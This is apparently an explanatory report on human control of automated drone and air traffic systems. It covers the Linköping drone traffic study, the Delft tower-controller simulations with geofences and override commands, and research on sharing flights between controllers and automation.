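Automatic procedures can also give people time to think. Marchbank describes how the designers of the Aerosonde, a small uncrewed aircraft, automated the first steps after an engine failure. The aircraft reduces its electrical load and turns for home, so the operator, who has seen the warning, can concentrate on what to do next.

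Problems can arise when a person and an automatic procedure share the job of recovering from a failure. In August 2021, an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed military aircraft, had been flying for 14 hours when its ground workstation locked up. The aircraft had a programmed procedure for returning to base, but it arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed a few miles from the base. Air Force investigators found that it would have descended on a normal approach if the pilot had cut the ground link. A drone traffic system would need a clear rule about who is in charge once a fallback begins, and supervisors would need to rehearse it.

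A remote pilot can still take over a single drone by hand. If one aircraft has a damaged rotor and the rest are flying normally, the pilot can give it her full attention and perhaps land it in an empty car park. Manual control is not a workable fallback for a whole system. At the US guideline of roughly 18 aircraft per sector, 200 drones would need twelve teams of controllers on standby for a failure that might never happen. The teams would have to learn the positions of all 200 aircraft in the first few minutes, when the traffic is densest, and most of the drones could have landed before the teams were ready.

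## Choosing which decisions people keep: the Linköping drone traffic study

If people cannot steer a whole city's drones by hand, any control they have must come from other decisions. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden have tried to identify those decisions with LFV, the Swedish air navigation service. In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) designed a drone traffic system with help from people in air traffic control and examined what a human supervisor would still be free to decide.

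The paper defines human autonomy as "the freedom to reason without constraints from authority and preconceptions". A supervisor can have this freedom but lack the right or the practical means to change what the system does. The paper discusses both the freedom to reason and the power to make changes, but does not always distinguish them.

### "The Computer in Brussels"

The team began with a workshop for four people. Three worked with air traffic control, and two of those also managed airports. The fourth worked with incident management and airport equipment, and flew drones as a hobby. The participants tried a simulator of drone traffic over a city, setting up geofences and watching how the traffic changed. They then discussed what could go wrong.

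The researchers identified 19 potential problem situations from the recording. Some involved regular traffic, such as drone taxis and arriving aircraft. Others were disturbances (such as noise, bad weather or rogue drones), scheduled events (such as a football match) and emergencies (such as a fire).

The participants kept referring to "The Computer in Brussels", their name for central automation that controllers have no control over and simply follow. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius do not identify the system. The Network Manager's slot software is the obvious candidate, but this is an inference. The researchers also use the name for the imagined central planner in their own design. They treat the participants' references to it as an example of people giving up autonomy to automation, but do not report how many of the four participants used the name or whether they minded following the system.

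The researchers then wrote five scenarios. The main one follows Sam, a fictional air traffic controller who does the job of a drone traffic manager. Without ever steering a drone, she closes the airspace around a hospital while an ambulance helicopter lands, solves a problem between two delivery companies whose drones keep dodging each other, and reserves the airspace over a stadium for a television company's drones.

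Five people with a background in air traffic control discussed this scenario in a second workshop, held by video. They liked temporary geofences that they could plan for, but pointed out that regular aircraft are never exactly on time, so someone would always have to replan. They wondered whether a supervisor would have time to react, and concluded that if she didn't, the system would have to automate or delegate the task. They also asked who decides which drones go first, and found that nobody had set a principle for it.

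Workshops like these are good at finding problems that designers have missed. With so few participants, they cannot show how common these views are among controllers. The researchers also did not measure anyone's skill or test how much authority a supervisor would have in practice.

### Six levels of decision

The team sorted out who decides what using a scale of six levels of cognitive control from the Joint Control Framework, a method Lundberg and Johansson published in 2020 for describing how people and automation control something together. The top two levels concern why a system does something, the middle two what it does, and the bottom two how it does it.

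Suppose residents complain about drone noise in the evenings. This invented case needs a decision at every level:

| Level | Decision | Example | Who decides in the Linköping design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Framing | What kind of situation is this? | Drones over homes are a noise problem as well as a safety problem | Largely whoever designs the central system |
| 5. Goals | What should the system achieve? | Quieter evenings | Regulators, local government and drone operators |
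| 4. Trade-offs | How much of one goal is worth giving up for another? | At most 20 flights an hour over the district after 8 p.m., even if parcels arrive later | The drone traffic manager, within the rules |
| 3. Generic plans | Which reusable pattern fits? | A geofence that keeps out through traffic | The drone traffic manager |
| 2. Implementation | How does the pattern apply here? | The geofence covers twelve streets, and flights get routes around it | The manager places the geofence, and the operators' systems plan the routes |
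| 1. Steering | How does this drone move? | One drone turns left before the church | The operators' systems |

Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius assign level 2, implementation, to the drone operators when they describe the system's architecture, but later write that controllers work mainly on levels 2 and 3. The split in the table fits what Sam does in the scenario.

Decisions at one level restrict the choices at others. If the designers think only about collisions, the system may not let anyone set a noise limit. Lower levels can also restrict higher ones, because a goal of quiet evenings can't be met if every available drone is loud.

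The scale is useful for asking what a person controls, but the study does not test whether it is the right scale. The researchers used its six levels as their starting categories when they analysed the workshops, so it is unsurprising that the participants' comments fit them.

### Planning two delivery services before take-off

The two delivery companies in Sam's scenario have hubs close together. On a busy afternoon, their drones cross paths so often that avoidance manoeuvres make the airspace inefficient. In the original scenario, Sam steps in after this has started. For their simulator, the researchers moved her task earlier, to after both companies had received approval for the risk to people on the ground but before any drone had taken off.

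They then played through the task themselves and charted one run in a notation called the Score. Time runs from left to right and the six levels from bottom to top. Each dot marks something the operator sees, decides or does.

| Time (min:s) | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 0:13 | Opens the two planned services and notices that their routes cross |
| 0:26 | Starts checking speeds, heights and drones per minute, and finds that both services use the same heights |
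| 1:06 | Runs the simulated traffic forward and sees crosses where the software predicts conflicts |
| 1:33 | Decides that there are enough conflicts around the hubs to justify stepping in |
| 1:47 | Puts a geofence around each hub that admits only that hub's own drones |
| 2:08 | Runs the traffic forward again and finds that the services still conflict between the hubs |
| 2:40 | Moves one service to a different height |
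| 3:06 | Runs the traffic forward once more to look for new conflicts |
| 3:23 | Decides that the two services no longer conflict |

The operator spent 135 seconds understanding and removing the predicted conflicts, which appeared at 1:08. That is nine times as long as the supervisor had in the earlier example of two drones flying straight at each other. Here, taking another five minutes would only have delayed the first delivery.

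Acting early also let the operator find out, without putting any drones at risk, that the geofences solved only part of the problem. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius count four rounds in the run in which the operator judged the situation, changed something, looked at the result and thought again. They argue that a design that has people act as late as possible leaves them fewer options and less time to question their understanding of the problem.

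The time of three minutes and 23 seconds is weak evidence of how long a working supervisor would need, because the researchers knew the simulator and had played the scenario several times. The run contained only two services and no surprises. Ten services would form 45 pairs that might cross, and a supervisor might have to consider many of them at once. The controllers at the second workshop had discussed only the version with live traffic, because the change to planning before take-off came later.

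The display showed routes and conflicts but not noise or crowds, so the operator could not see whether the geofences had pushed drones over a playground. The researchers recognise this problem. A simpler map might help an operator resolve conflicts faster, but it would also make it harder to notice that other things matter besides conflicts.

### The ambulance helicopter and the missing tube

Early planning helps less with events that nobody could schedule. In the scenario, Sam hears over the radio that an ambulance helicopter is approaching the hospital. She sets up a temporary geofence and sends the drones around it, clockwise at the lower level and anticlockwise at the upper one. In the second workshop, a participant asked what would happen if the helicopter landed somewhere else.

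The group considered a geofence that moves with the helicopter, a fixed temporary one, and a dedicated tube, which is an air corridor reserved for that flight. The best choice would depend partly on whether the drones could get out of the way in time.

The Linköping concept assumed free flight, in which drones choose their own routes within the restrictions. A planner built on this idea works with geofences and flight levels and may not support tubes. In that case, if Sam sees that a tube would be the best solution, she has no way to create it, even though she has the right to protect the helicopter and perhaps enough time and skill.

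She could improvise by drawing a long, narrow geofence along the helicopter's path, which might have much the same effect if the tool lets her draw it quickly enough. But the planner would treat the geofence as a closed area and might stop drones from crossing behind the helicopter even when that would be safe. If she instead told the system to clear the way, it might lack a procedure for doing so, or exempt some drones that she wanted to move.

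She lost the practical means to change a plan, which can happen without anyone refusing her anything. The decision that stopped her was a framing decision, at level 6, which the designers made long before the flight. A ready-made tube would have given her another option within seconds. The group had sketched a grid of tubes along a predefined road network, but for a different scenario.

Designers cannot foresee every solution a supervisor might want, but before settling the basic concepts they could at least ask controllers to bring awkward cases to a simulator, as this participant did. Supervisors will also need tools for intervening during flight, which this study did not test.

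### Whether giving up steering increases autonomy

Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius argue that a supervisor can gain autonomy by giving up steering. Steering a city's drones one by one would leave her no time to plan ahead or reconsider what was going on, whereas letting software steer frees her to work on plans and rules. They conclude that controllers are still autonomous if they set the goals, regulations and plans, even without steering or making adjustments on the spot.

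This argument is convincing about the limits of attention. For drones, though, it compares the proposed job with one that nobody has, since all sides already expect software to steer the drones. A controller of crewed aircraft would give up steering, which she does every day. In either case, the time saved helps the controller only if her employer lets her use it for planning instead of giving her a second city to supervise.

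Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius themselves raise a more serious problem, which is that The Computer in Brussels might be able to do the planning as well. After watching the simulated episode, a programmer could easily write a rule that puts a geofence around any two neighbouring hubs and assigns their services to different heights. The supervisor would then only check the result, and software might later do that too. The researchers expect that designers could gradually add such rules, or machine learning, until the person is completely out of the control loop. To regain some autonomy, the supervisor would need to see how the software makes its decisions and have new ways to influence them.

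Their argument about attention gives no reason to stop this process. If handing over steering frees a person to plan, then handing over planning frees her to make trade-offs, and handing those over frees her to think about goals. One possible reason to stop is accountability. Software may be better at calculating how much noise a new route will cause, but residents can still reasonably want a person to decide how much they should put up with, and to answer for that decision. The paper hints at this when it calls the design of autonomous systems "inherently a question of power", but it does not say which decisions should stay with people.

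Another difficulty is that rules already govern much of what happens at the upper levels. The paper acknowledges that controllers in its design lack full autonomy at levels 4 to 6 for this reason. Sam can set limits on noise, congestion and risk, some of them negotiable, but the goals behind those limits come from regulators, the city and the drone companies. European flow managers are in a similar position. The paper's conclusion describes controllers who set goals and regulations, which is more authority than Sam has.

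The autonomy gained by automating the steering may therefore go to someone other than the person on shift, who might end up with less control over the traffic even if people as a whole had more. In another of the group's scenarios, a "super user" builds the reusable patterns that supervisors place in the airspace. That person could give Sam a tube for the helicopter or leave it out. Regulators and city planners would also have more influence over drones that follow rules automatically.

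A city could avoid this by giving supervisors a wide range in which to set limits and a formal role in designing the patterns and priority rules. Otherwise, a supervisor could lose the power to steer and gain little in return. She would also need the skill to use her new authority well. The paper notes that each level calls for different skills and practice, but leaves open whether someone who has never separated traffic can plan it well.

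### Later work and the controllers' response

The group continued this work in HAIKU, a European research project (2022–2025) that developed digital assistants for six uses in aviation. According to Linköping University's *HAIKU*, the university led the work on an assistant for urban air mobility coordinators, whose job resembles the drone traffic manager's. The assistant was meant to help with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and unusual situations, using technology from the group's earlier drone simulator.

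*Periodic Reporting for period 1*, in the European Union's research database CORDIS, records that all six uses had gone through a first validation session by February 2024, but it gives no findings about how people worked with the drone assistant. The detailed results are in two validation reports, which CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists among the project's documents.

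HAIKU also combined the six levels with the more familiar levels of automation, which describe how much of a task the machine does. In a 2026 article in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou applied the combined scale to six aviation assistants, probably HAIKU's own, by analysing one scenario for each in an online workshop. Most of the assistants spanned several levels of automation, so a single number would have described them poorly. The six levels describe what kind of work the machine does. Software that keeps a vehicle in its lane and software that adapts to a new situation may both act without help, but they take very different decisions away from people. The workshop assessed designs and did not measure how well anyone performed with them.

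The group's more direct evidence from controllers concerns airliners. Sweden expects more en-route traffic and too few staff to handle it, so Lundberg, Klang and colleagues designed an assistant that could take over some of a controller's tasks, described in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (2025). Five people took part in the workshop, though one joined online with limited input and another attended only the design session. Two controllers tried the first two versions in a simulator. Each message from the assistant had a timer, and the assistant took a default action if the controller did nothing, so the controller again had a time-limited veto.

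The participants considered the first version, which coordinated with the neighbouring sector on a route near the border, workable, although it showed more detail than they wanted. They had much stronger doubts about the second, which offered to manage one flight and resolve its conflicts with three others. Any of the other aircraft might ask for a new route at any moment, and the participants did not know how the assistant would respond. They wanted to know what it would take into account and how flexible it would be. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most situations and handed back only some difficult ones.

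That is close to Bainbridge's concern about automation, and it bears on the 2021 argument. These participants were reluctant to give up resolving conflicts, even though giving it up might have freed them to plan. They were handling only a few airliners, which a person can separate by hand, so their reluctance does not show that a drone traffic manager should keep resolving conflicts. It does suggest the case for giving up steering is weaker in crewed traffic.

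Workshop participants helped design a third version for a flight from Norway to Poland. The aircraft first has to head east to avoid an area over Germany, and it may be up to 30 minutes before it can turn onto a shorter route. The controller would ask the assistant to watch for that moment. When the direct route was clear of restricted areas, the assistant would alert her and open a tool for checking conflicts with other aircraft. She would then spend about ten seconds on that check herself.

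The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts, even though both checks are level 2 tasks. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that trust may depend on the existing tool that the assistant uses for each check. Alternatively, controllers may be more careful with a task that serves safety than with one that saves fuel. One workshop cannot settle which explanation is right, but under either one, designers need to consider more than a task's level when deciding what to automate.

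## Giving tower controllers tools to override the drone system: the Delft experiments

The Linköping study left open what tools a supervisor would need once the drones are in the air. Janisch's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (2026), examines this question for airports, where drones and crewed aircraft most need the same airspace. He and his colleagues built a display that lets a tower controller close areas to drones and, in later versions, give orders to a single drone. Licensed controllers tried it in three simulations.

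### An airport between two cities

Most of the work is set at Rotterdam The Hague Airport, which has one runway and about 50,000 flights a year. A drone carrying medical supplies straight from a hospital in The Hague to one in Rotterdam would cross the path of aircraft about to land, and avoiding that path would require a long detour.

Airliners fly below 120 metres, the usual ceiling for drones, only near the runway. Light aircraft whose pilots navigate by sight stay low for longer. Ambulance helicopters, which made up a tenth of the airport's flights in 2023, are the hardest to plan for. They leave in any direction, fly low, and land near hospitals and motorways.

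Janisch assumes that a central UTM system directs all the drones and makes routing decisions without human involvement. He also assumes that the system does not move drones out of the way of crewed aircraft by itself, because no flight rules yet specify how it should. The tower controller does this instead, using dynamic airspace reconfiguration, a power that European rules give to air traffic control.

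To let a light aircraft land, for example, the controller switches on a geofence across its route. The system shows her the drones' new paths. Once the aircraft has landed, she reopens the area and the drones return to their original routes.

This method, called segregation, gives drones and crewed aircraft different blocks of airspace. Controllers are used to separation, in which aircraft share the same airspace. The difference mattered a great deal in the simulations.

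The same geofence can affect two drones differently. In Europe, a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight needs a prior risk assessment, which may limit where it can go. The hospital drone may have several ways around a closed area. A drone inspecting a railway line has to stay close to the track, so a geofence across the track can end its mission. A controller who doesn't know which drone is doing which job cannot tell how her geofence will affect each one.

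Giving enough notice is another difficulty. European guidance suggests announcing a change about ten minutes ahead, which is reasonable for a scheduled arrival, but an ambulance helicopter may be in the air within that time. The simulations let controllers close areas without notice.

### A display that shows what the drones can do

The display draws on a method called ecological interface design. "Ecological" refers to the environment in which a person works, especially the limits it sets on safe action. A drone with five minutes of spare battery cannot make a ten-minute detour, whether a person or a computer orders it. If the screen shows that limit, the controller can check the software's route against it, or look for a better one, without doing the sums in her head. *About our Research*, from the Delft Ecological Design group at the same university, describes the aim as pictures that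 "go beyond giving access to data".

To find the relevant limits, Janisch used an abstraction hierarchy, a layered diagram with a system's purposes, such as safety and efficiency, at the top and its physical parts at the bottom. Lines between the layers show how the lower items serve the higher ones. For example, a drone's battery limits how far it can detour, which affects how efficiently traffic can flow. Air traffic control and UTM shared most of the functions in the diagram. But battery energy, geofences and the demands of each drone's mission were new to tower controllers, so the display had to show them.

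The tool looks like a radar screen, refreshed every five seconds, with a grid of squares laid over the map. Clicking on a drone brings up its route, mission and priority. In the first version, clicking also drew two boundaries on the map, one for the detour the drone's battery allowed and one for the furthest it could stray on the way to its destination. Clicking on a square closes it to drones. The drones' new routes then appear, along with the delay in minutes. If a drone has no way through, it waits, and an exclamation mark appears above it.

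The researchers added more commands after each simulation:

| Command | What it does | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Close an area | The system sends all drones around it, and sends out any already inside | All three |
| Reroute | One drone takes a route that the controller chooses | Second |
| Orbit or loiter | One drone waits near its present position | Second and third |
| Land | One drone lands immediately, which ends its mission | Second and third |
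| Divert | One drone flies to the nearest prepared landing site | Third |
| Paint an area | The controller closes many squares in one movement | Third |
| Protect a flight | One click closes the squares along a crewed aircraft's path | Third |

### Nine controllers with nothing but geofences

Janisch, van Aken and Borst (2022) originally published the results of the first simulation in *Ecological Collaborative Interface for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management and Tower Control*. The simulation took place during the pandemic, so the nine participants joined from home through a web browser. All were licensed controllers from two European countries, and five were working in towers at the time.

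They had to keep drones at least 600 metres horizontally from crewed aircraft and, equally important, add as little as possible to the drones' flight times. They could open and close squares on the grid but could not instruct any aircraft or drone directly.

Participants faced four traffic scenarios. One featured airliners, another light aircraft, and a third an ambulance helicopter among other traffic. The fourth combined them all and had twice as many aircraft and drones. Each participant completed every scenario twice, once with squares one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) wide and once with squares one kilometre wide. Each run lasted five minutes. The researchers had put every aircraft and drone on course for a conflict.

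Drones came within 600 metres of crewed aircraft nine times, an average of once every eight runs. More than half of these cases involved ambulance helicopters. The researchers had deliberately created the conflicts, so the count is weak evidence of how often this would happen at a real airport. The 600-metre minimum was a proposal from earlier research, and no official minimum exists for small drones and crewed aircraft.

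Smaller squares let drones come closer on average in all four scenarios. This may be partly because an aircraft flying down the middle of a row of one-kilometre squares has only 500 metres of protected air on either side, 100 metres less than the rule required. A row of the larger squares gives it about 930 metres. The smaller squares also made participants click more to get information in two scenarios, and they did not reliably save the drones time. Most participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the change in size.

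Most participants used the geofences to steer drones, although the researchers had expected them to close the airspace around a crewed aircraft and let the drones find their own way. Participants closed a square in front of a drone to push it onto a path behind a landing aircraft, much as an en-route controller turns a slower aircraft to pass behind a faster one. Sometimes the drone took a different path than they intended, and sometimes the closed square also diverted another drone into conflict with a different aircraft.

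One participant found a way to make a drone wait. The controller had closed the approach to the runway for a departing flight and knew it would soon reopen. The software had no information about how long the closure would last, so it planned a long detour. The controller then closed more squares north of the airport until the drone had nowhere to go and began to circle, ready to cross as soon as the departing aircraft had passed. This saved that drone time, but such tricks forced some other drones into long detours.

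Participants asked for a command telling a drone to wait. Janisch concluded that geofences alone were not enough, because controllers could not use them to specify what they wanted a particular drone to do.

The participants' ratings of the display gave mixed support to the ecological approach. Participants found the drones' routes, the priority colours and the state of the geofences most useful. Those who concentrated on safety made little use of the battery boundaries, but others, who tried harder to limit delays, said the boundaries helped them predict what a drone would do.

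Most participants also said they would have let high-priority drones go ahead of light aircraft if they could have instructed the pilots. European rules give light aircraft priority, even over drones carrying medical supplies, and better tools would not have let the controllers change that.

### Two controllers with commands for single drones

In the first simulation, participants could give the drones their full attention. The second tested whether a tower controller could manage them on top of the normal job. It was part of AURA, a European research project on connecting air traffic control with UTM, and simulated Valencia Airport, which drones would have to cross when delivering between the city and an industrial area.

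Two licensed tower controllers, neither active at the time, took turns in the tower and approach positions over five days in Madrid. They spoke by radio to a pilot who played the crews of all the crewed aircraft. Another pilot supervised the drone fleet. The controllers also had to put flight strips, which carry the details of each flight, in the right order. This made them look away from the screen, as controllers in a real tower do to watch the runway.

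Each of the four scenarios lasted 75 minutes and contained 20 to 34 crewed flights and about 185 drone flights. The designers replaced the regular grid with areas that matched the usual routes of crewed aircraft. They also added two corridors, one near each end of the runway, where high-priority drones could cross.

In the early runs, the controllers often closed a corridor and then ordered the approaching drones to orbit or take another route. They expected to reopen the corridor soon and did not want the software to send the drones on a long detour. Such detours had also been a problem in the first simulation, but the controllers could now prevent them with a direct command.

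In later runs, and when crewed traffic was heavy, the controllers moved to what Janisch calls "activate and forget", closing an area in good time and leaving the rest to the software. This took less effort, and they said they felt more comfortable with it. But one of them said it was easy to forget the drones when crewed traffic was busy. If a controller forgot to close an area in time, somebody still had to move the drones before the aircraft arrived. In one case, a drone failed to leave a closed area ahead of a landing helicopter, and the controller rerouted it by hand.

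The controllers never used the land command, even in emergencies, and they ignored a window that listed drones about to enter closed airspace. They used the reroute command heavily and micromanaged some drones. They suggested limiting the tools to the bare minimum so that controllers would be less tempted to intervene in the software's decisions.

The controllers left most areas open throughout, because the drones stayed low and most crewed aircraft flew above them. That may change if drone operators extend their flights above 500 feet, where they would have to share the air with crewed traffic, as Teutsch (2023) expects in *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Drones with Varying Mission Requirements*.

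Two people are too few to show what controllers in general would do. The set-up may also have encouraged them to steer, because they could often act faster than the software, which took a few seconds to work out new routes. The simulation is more useful for identifying the two strategies than for choosing between them.

### Ten controllers with conflict warnings

Janisch, Wen and colleagues first reported the third simulation, which was again set in Rotterdam, in *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation* (2024). Six of the ten participants were active tower controllers, two were former tower controllers, and two were controllers without a tower rating.

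The new version was meant to fix the main weaknesses of the earlier ones. If the software predicted that a drone and a crewed aircraft would be in the same square at the same time, it turned the square red. Clicking on the square showed which drone and aircraft were involved. New tools for closing many squares at once made it easier to protect a whole flight. The warnings ignored height, so a red square did not always mean that the two would come close to each other. The participants knew this.

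The traffic was more realistic too. The researchers used real wind data, and a drone that met too much wind or ran low on battery diverted to an alternative landing site. Surveillance drones had to stay in a narrow corridor around their route. If a closed area blocked the corridor, the drone flew to the edge of that area and waited.

Every participant handled three scenarios, each with five crewed aircraft and 20 to 22 drones. The scenarios contained two to four planted conflicts and up to two drone emergencies. The required horizontal distance was now 1,000 metres. Half the participants also had to consider a vertical minimum of 500 feet, so the researchers could see whether ignoring height made the job easier. As in the first simulation, participants could not instruct crewed aircraft.

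The display helped controllers detect conflicts, but they could not always resolve them, and drones came too close to crewed aircraft several times. Controllers who preferred to steer individual drones struggled the most.

This test is stronger than the second simulation, but still small. It may make the concept look better than it would in a real tower, where controllers would also be talking to pilots and looking out of the window. On the other hand, the drone system in the test did nothing to avoid crewed aircraft on its own, and a real one might.

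### Steering single drones or closing larger areas

Janisch calls steering individual drones the active strategy and closing larger areas the passive one. "Passive" is slightly misleading, because the controller still has to look ahead, decide which areas to close, and remember to close them in time.

He judges that the passive strategy was safest overall, while the active one worked best as a last resort when a drone and a crewed aircraft were about to meet. This is plausible, since a large closed area protects an aircraft from every drone that obeys the closure, including drones the controller has not noticed. But the participants chose their own strategies, and a controller who notices a conflict late has more reason to steer. Some of the problems that accompanied steering may therefore have come from the situations in which controllers used it. Assigning the strategies at random would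 give a clearer answer.

The passive strategy also takes less work when crewed traffic is heavy, because one closure deals with many drones. If controllers steer each drone instead, they are back to making decisions at the lowest of the six Linköping levels.

This usually makes the drones' flights longer. Closing an area for ten minutes when an aircraft needs it for only two delays drones for no benefit, and some may have to abandon their missions. A controller who steers can hold one drone for 30 seconds and then let it continue. That drone saves time, but if she holds it by closing squares, as in the first simulation, she may delay several others.

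Controllers differ on which strategy they prefer. The two in Valencia favoured the passive strategy as the standard method. In a later study by Yiyuan Zou and Clark Borst, which Janisch cites, most of the twelve controllers and twelve drone experts preferred to control drones actively. Preference is a poor guide to safety here, as feeling in control was in the earlier Delft simulator study, where drivers sometimes felt more in control when they had reacted late.

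### Why seeing a conflict was not enough

Drones are slow, which makes them hard to move out of the way in time. In the third simulation they averaged about 24 knots (12 metres a second). Suppose an ambulance helicopter is approaching a drone at 120 knots (an assumed speed), and the drone turns off the helicopter's path at a right angle. To keep 1,000 metres between them, the drone has to turn when the helicopter is still about 5 kilometres away, some 80 seconds before the helicopter reaches the place where the drone turned.

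If the drone is only 3 kilometres from the airport, even an order given at the moment of take-off would come too late, and the helicopter would pass about 600 metres from the drone. The controller would have to clear the route before take-off, but she may not know which way the helicopter is going until shortly before then. A warning that appears a minute ahead can therefore be correct and still come too late for her to meet the required distance.

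Habits from crewed traffic cause trouble here. A controller who sees two aircraft converging can usually tell one pilot to turn. The pilot repeats the instruction and carries it out, and the other aircraft carry on as before. So she can wait until she is fairly sure there is a conflict, then solve it with a small change.

A geofence has to be large and in place early, before anyone can be sure that it is needed. It affects every drone in the area, and none of them confirms what it is about to do. Geofences work worst when a controller closes one square at the last moment, as if she were turning one aircraft. Orders to individual drones fit her habits better, but they don't make the drones any faster.

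The lack of flight rules adds to this. Pilots follow rules about who gives way and on which side to pass, so a controller can usually predict what they will do without instructions. In the simulations, the software looked for the best route for the drone around a closed area, which might pass in front of a landing aircraft or behind it.

Janisch attributes the failures to unpredictable drone routes, a poor match with controllers' usual strategies, and the limits of geofences for resolving conflicts at short notice. A better display could help with the unpredictable routes, but it could do little about the limits of geofences.

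### An override needs a predictable response

The controllers in these simulations had far more authority than the drone traffic manager with the ten-second countdown. They could close airspace whenever they liked, and in the later versions they could overrule the software's choice of route. But they sometimes got results they did not want because they could not predict how the software would respond.

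Suppose a controller closes an area to protect a landing aircraft, and three drones are heading towards that area. One goes north, one goes south, and the third, which is inspecting a railway, waits at the edge. If the controller can foresee these responses, she can decide whether they are acceptable. Otherwise, she has to watch all three drones and perhaps close another area when the southbound one heads for a helicopter. The second closure may set other drones moving. Janisch warns that such knock-on effects could make the controller's task unstable as the number of drones grows.

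An override therefore gives a person control only if she can predict, at least roughly, what the system will do next. This is part of information, one of the four things that meaningful control requires. She needs to know what would happen after her decision as well as see the current traffic.

The ecological display already showed the limits on a drone's movements, such as its battery range, which narrowed down what it might do. Within those limits the software could still choose among several routes, and the controller had to wait to see which one it picked. A preview like the one in the Linköping simulator could show her the route before she confirmed a closure.

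The need for predictability also helps explain why the Valencia controllers liked the orbit command so much. It affects one drone, which stays roughly where it is. Landing is just as easy to predict, but it ends the mission.

Controllers need more than predictable commands, however. In the third simulation, the participants who steered drones directly had the most trouble, although the immediate effects of their commands were the easiest to foresee. They also needed enough time for a slow drone to move out of the way and enough attention for all the other drones.

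Overriding the software also makes it less clear who is responsible. Under the concept, the controller answers for crewed aircraft and the UTM system manages the drones. When she reroutes a drone, she takes over part of the system's job. If that drone then collides with another, it is unclear whether she or the system's operator should answer for it. Janisch raises the question of responsibility but leaves it to future work.

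### The proposed remedies

Janisch recommends stricter fixed segregation, keeping drones permanently away from the standard routes of crewed aircraft. The Valencia simulation gives this some support. The airspace around the runway was closed to drones by default, height kept most of the other traffic apart, and the controllers rarely had to change anything. However, segregation keeps drones out of that airspace even when no crewed aircraft is there. As a compromise, the two Valencia controllers suggested letting drones fly closer to the airport at quiet times, on a planned schedule.

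He also proposes flight rules for drones near crewed aircraft. For example, a rule that drones always pass behind a landing aircraft would let a controller predict their paths without studying each one. None of the three simulations tested such rules. The rules would also have to work for drones that cannot leave a narrow corridor.

Greater transparency would mean showing controllers how the software reaches its decisions. Controllers also need ways to give the software better information. After the first simulation, the researchers suggested giving each geofence a time limit, so that a drone could wait two minutes instead of flying a ten-minute detour. They also suggested geofences that apply only to chosen drones, which would reduce the knock-on effects. The improved geofences in the third simulation included neither feature, so the value of both remains untested.

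Another proposal is to have a separate person open and close airspace. AURA had defined this role, the dynamic airspace reconfiguration manager, but its simulation gave the work to the tower controller. A separate manager could watch the drones while the tower controller dealt with crewed aircraft, and would be less likely to forget the drones at busy times. But the two would have to coordinate quickly. If the tower controller cleared the helicopter in the example above for take-off and the manager heard of it 30 seconds later, the helicopter would already have flown nearly 2 kilometres. None of the simulations compared one person doing both jobs with two people sharing them.

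The concept is also an awkward compromise between full segregation and full integration. Under full segregation, the controller could no longer command single drones and could only use geofences and instruct crewed aircraft. Full integration would let drones and crewed aircraft share airspace, but would require agreed minimum distances as well as flight rules. Janisch thinks integration could eventually work if people have suitable tools for moving between the two. This is still a hope based on the display's promise, because the losses of separation happened with its most advanced version.

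Even the strictest fixed routes cannot keep drones clear of a helicopter that has to land at the scene of an accident, so either the controller or the software will have to move them at short notice. The software might do this better. Path-planning methods that resolve such conflicts automatically already exist, but the Delft team deliberately left that function out of the third simulation to see how controllers would manage. The results therefore show how hard the task is for a controller with these tools, but not whether a controller needs to do it.

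## Dividing traffic between people and automation so that controllers keep practising

Software can take over one task, such as finding conflicts, for every flight in a sector, or it can take over every task for some of the flights. In the second arrangement, the controller still does the whole job for the remaining flights, and several research groups hope this will keep controllers in practice.

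De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, tested this division of traffic with controllers from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The centre is developing ARGOS, a system that would handle simple, routine flights by itself and leave the complex ones to controllers.

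De Rooij argues for dividing flights between the controller and the software. If the software instead proposes solutions for the controller to approve, she may have to analyse the whole situation again to check each proposal, which can take longer than solving the problem herself. When she and the software each have their own flights, neither has to repeat the other's work.

ARGOS would only partly follow this principle. At its first level, it suggests plans for all flights and the controller approves them. At the second, it runs the flights that an algorithm assigns to it, and she controls the others and can take any flight back. At the third, it runs everything and alerts her when it can't handle a flight. Only the second level regularly gives her flights to control from start to finish.

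### Six controllers choose their own flights

In de Rooij's first simulation, six controllers each worked 90 minutes of traffic, with 15 to 30 aircraft in the sector at a time. They could hand any flight to the software and take it back whenever they liked. The software kept its own flights apart by changing their altitudes. The controller had to solve any conflict between one of the software's flights and one of their own, which de Rooij calls a mixed conflict.

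The controllers kept flights for 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight, gave it a shortcut that the software could not give, and handed it straight back. Of the flights passed between the software and a controller, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. The share of flights a controller keeps is therefore a poor measure of how much she practises.

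Handing more flights to the automation did not reliably reduce the workload that controllers reported. One controller let the software run nearly the whole sector for about an hour, then started redirecting flights by hand. The controller described this as a test of the automation, but De Rooij suspects the reason was boredom.

All six paid less attention to the software's flights, although they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by a conflict alert because the software's aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (the screen showed automated flights in blue). A controller can therefore stay in practice on her own flights and still lose track of the others, which she would have to take over if the software failed.

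### Keeping neighbouring flights together

The controllers were happy to leave flights that crossed the sector at a steady height to automation, but wanted to keep those that had to climb or descend. Three of the six rejected automating one sector and leaving the next to a person. They thought the choice should depend on the traffic situation.

To find out what makes a flight complex, de Rooij showed 15 controllers real radar pictures with one extra flight added to each, 36 flights in all. The controllers largely agreed on which other aircraft made a flight harder to handle, mostly those that shared its range of heights and would pass within 10 nautical miles of it. So an algorithm could probably sort flights the same way for every controller.

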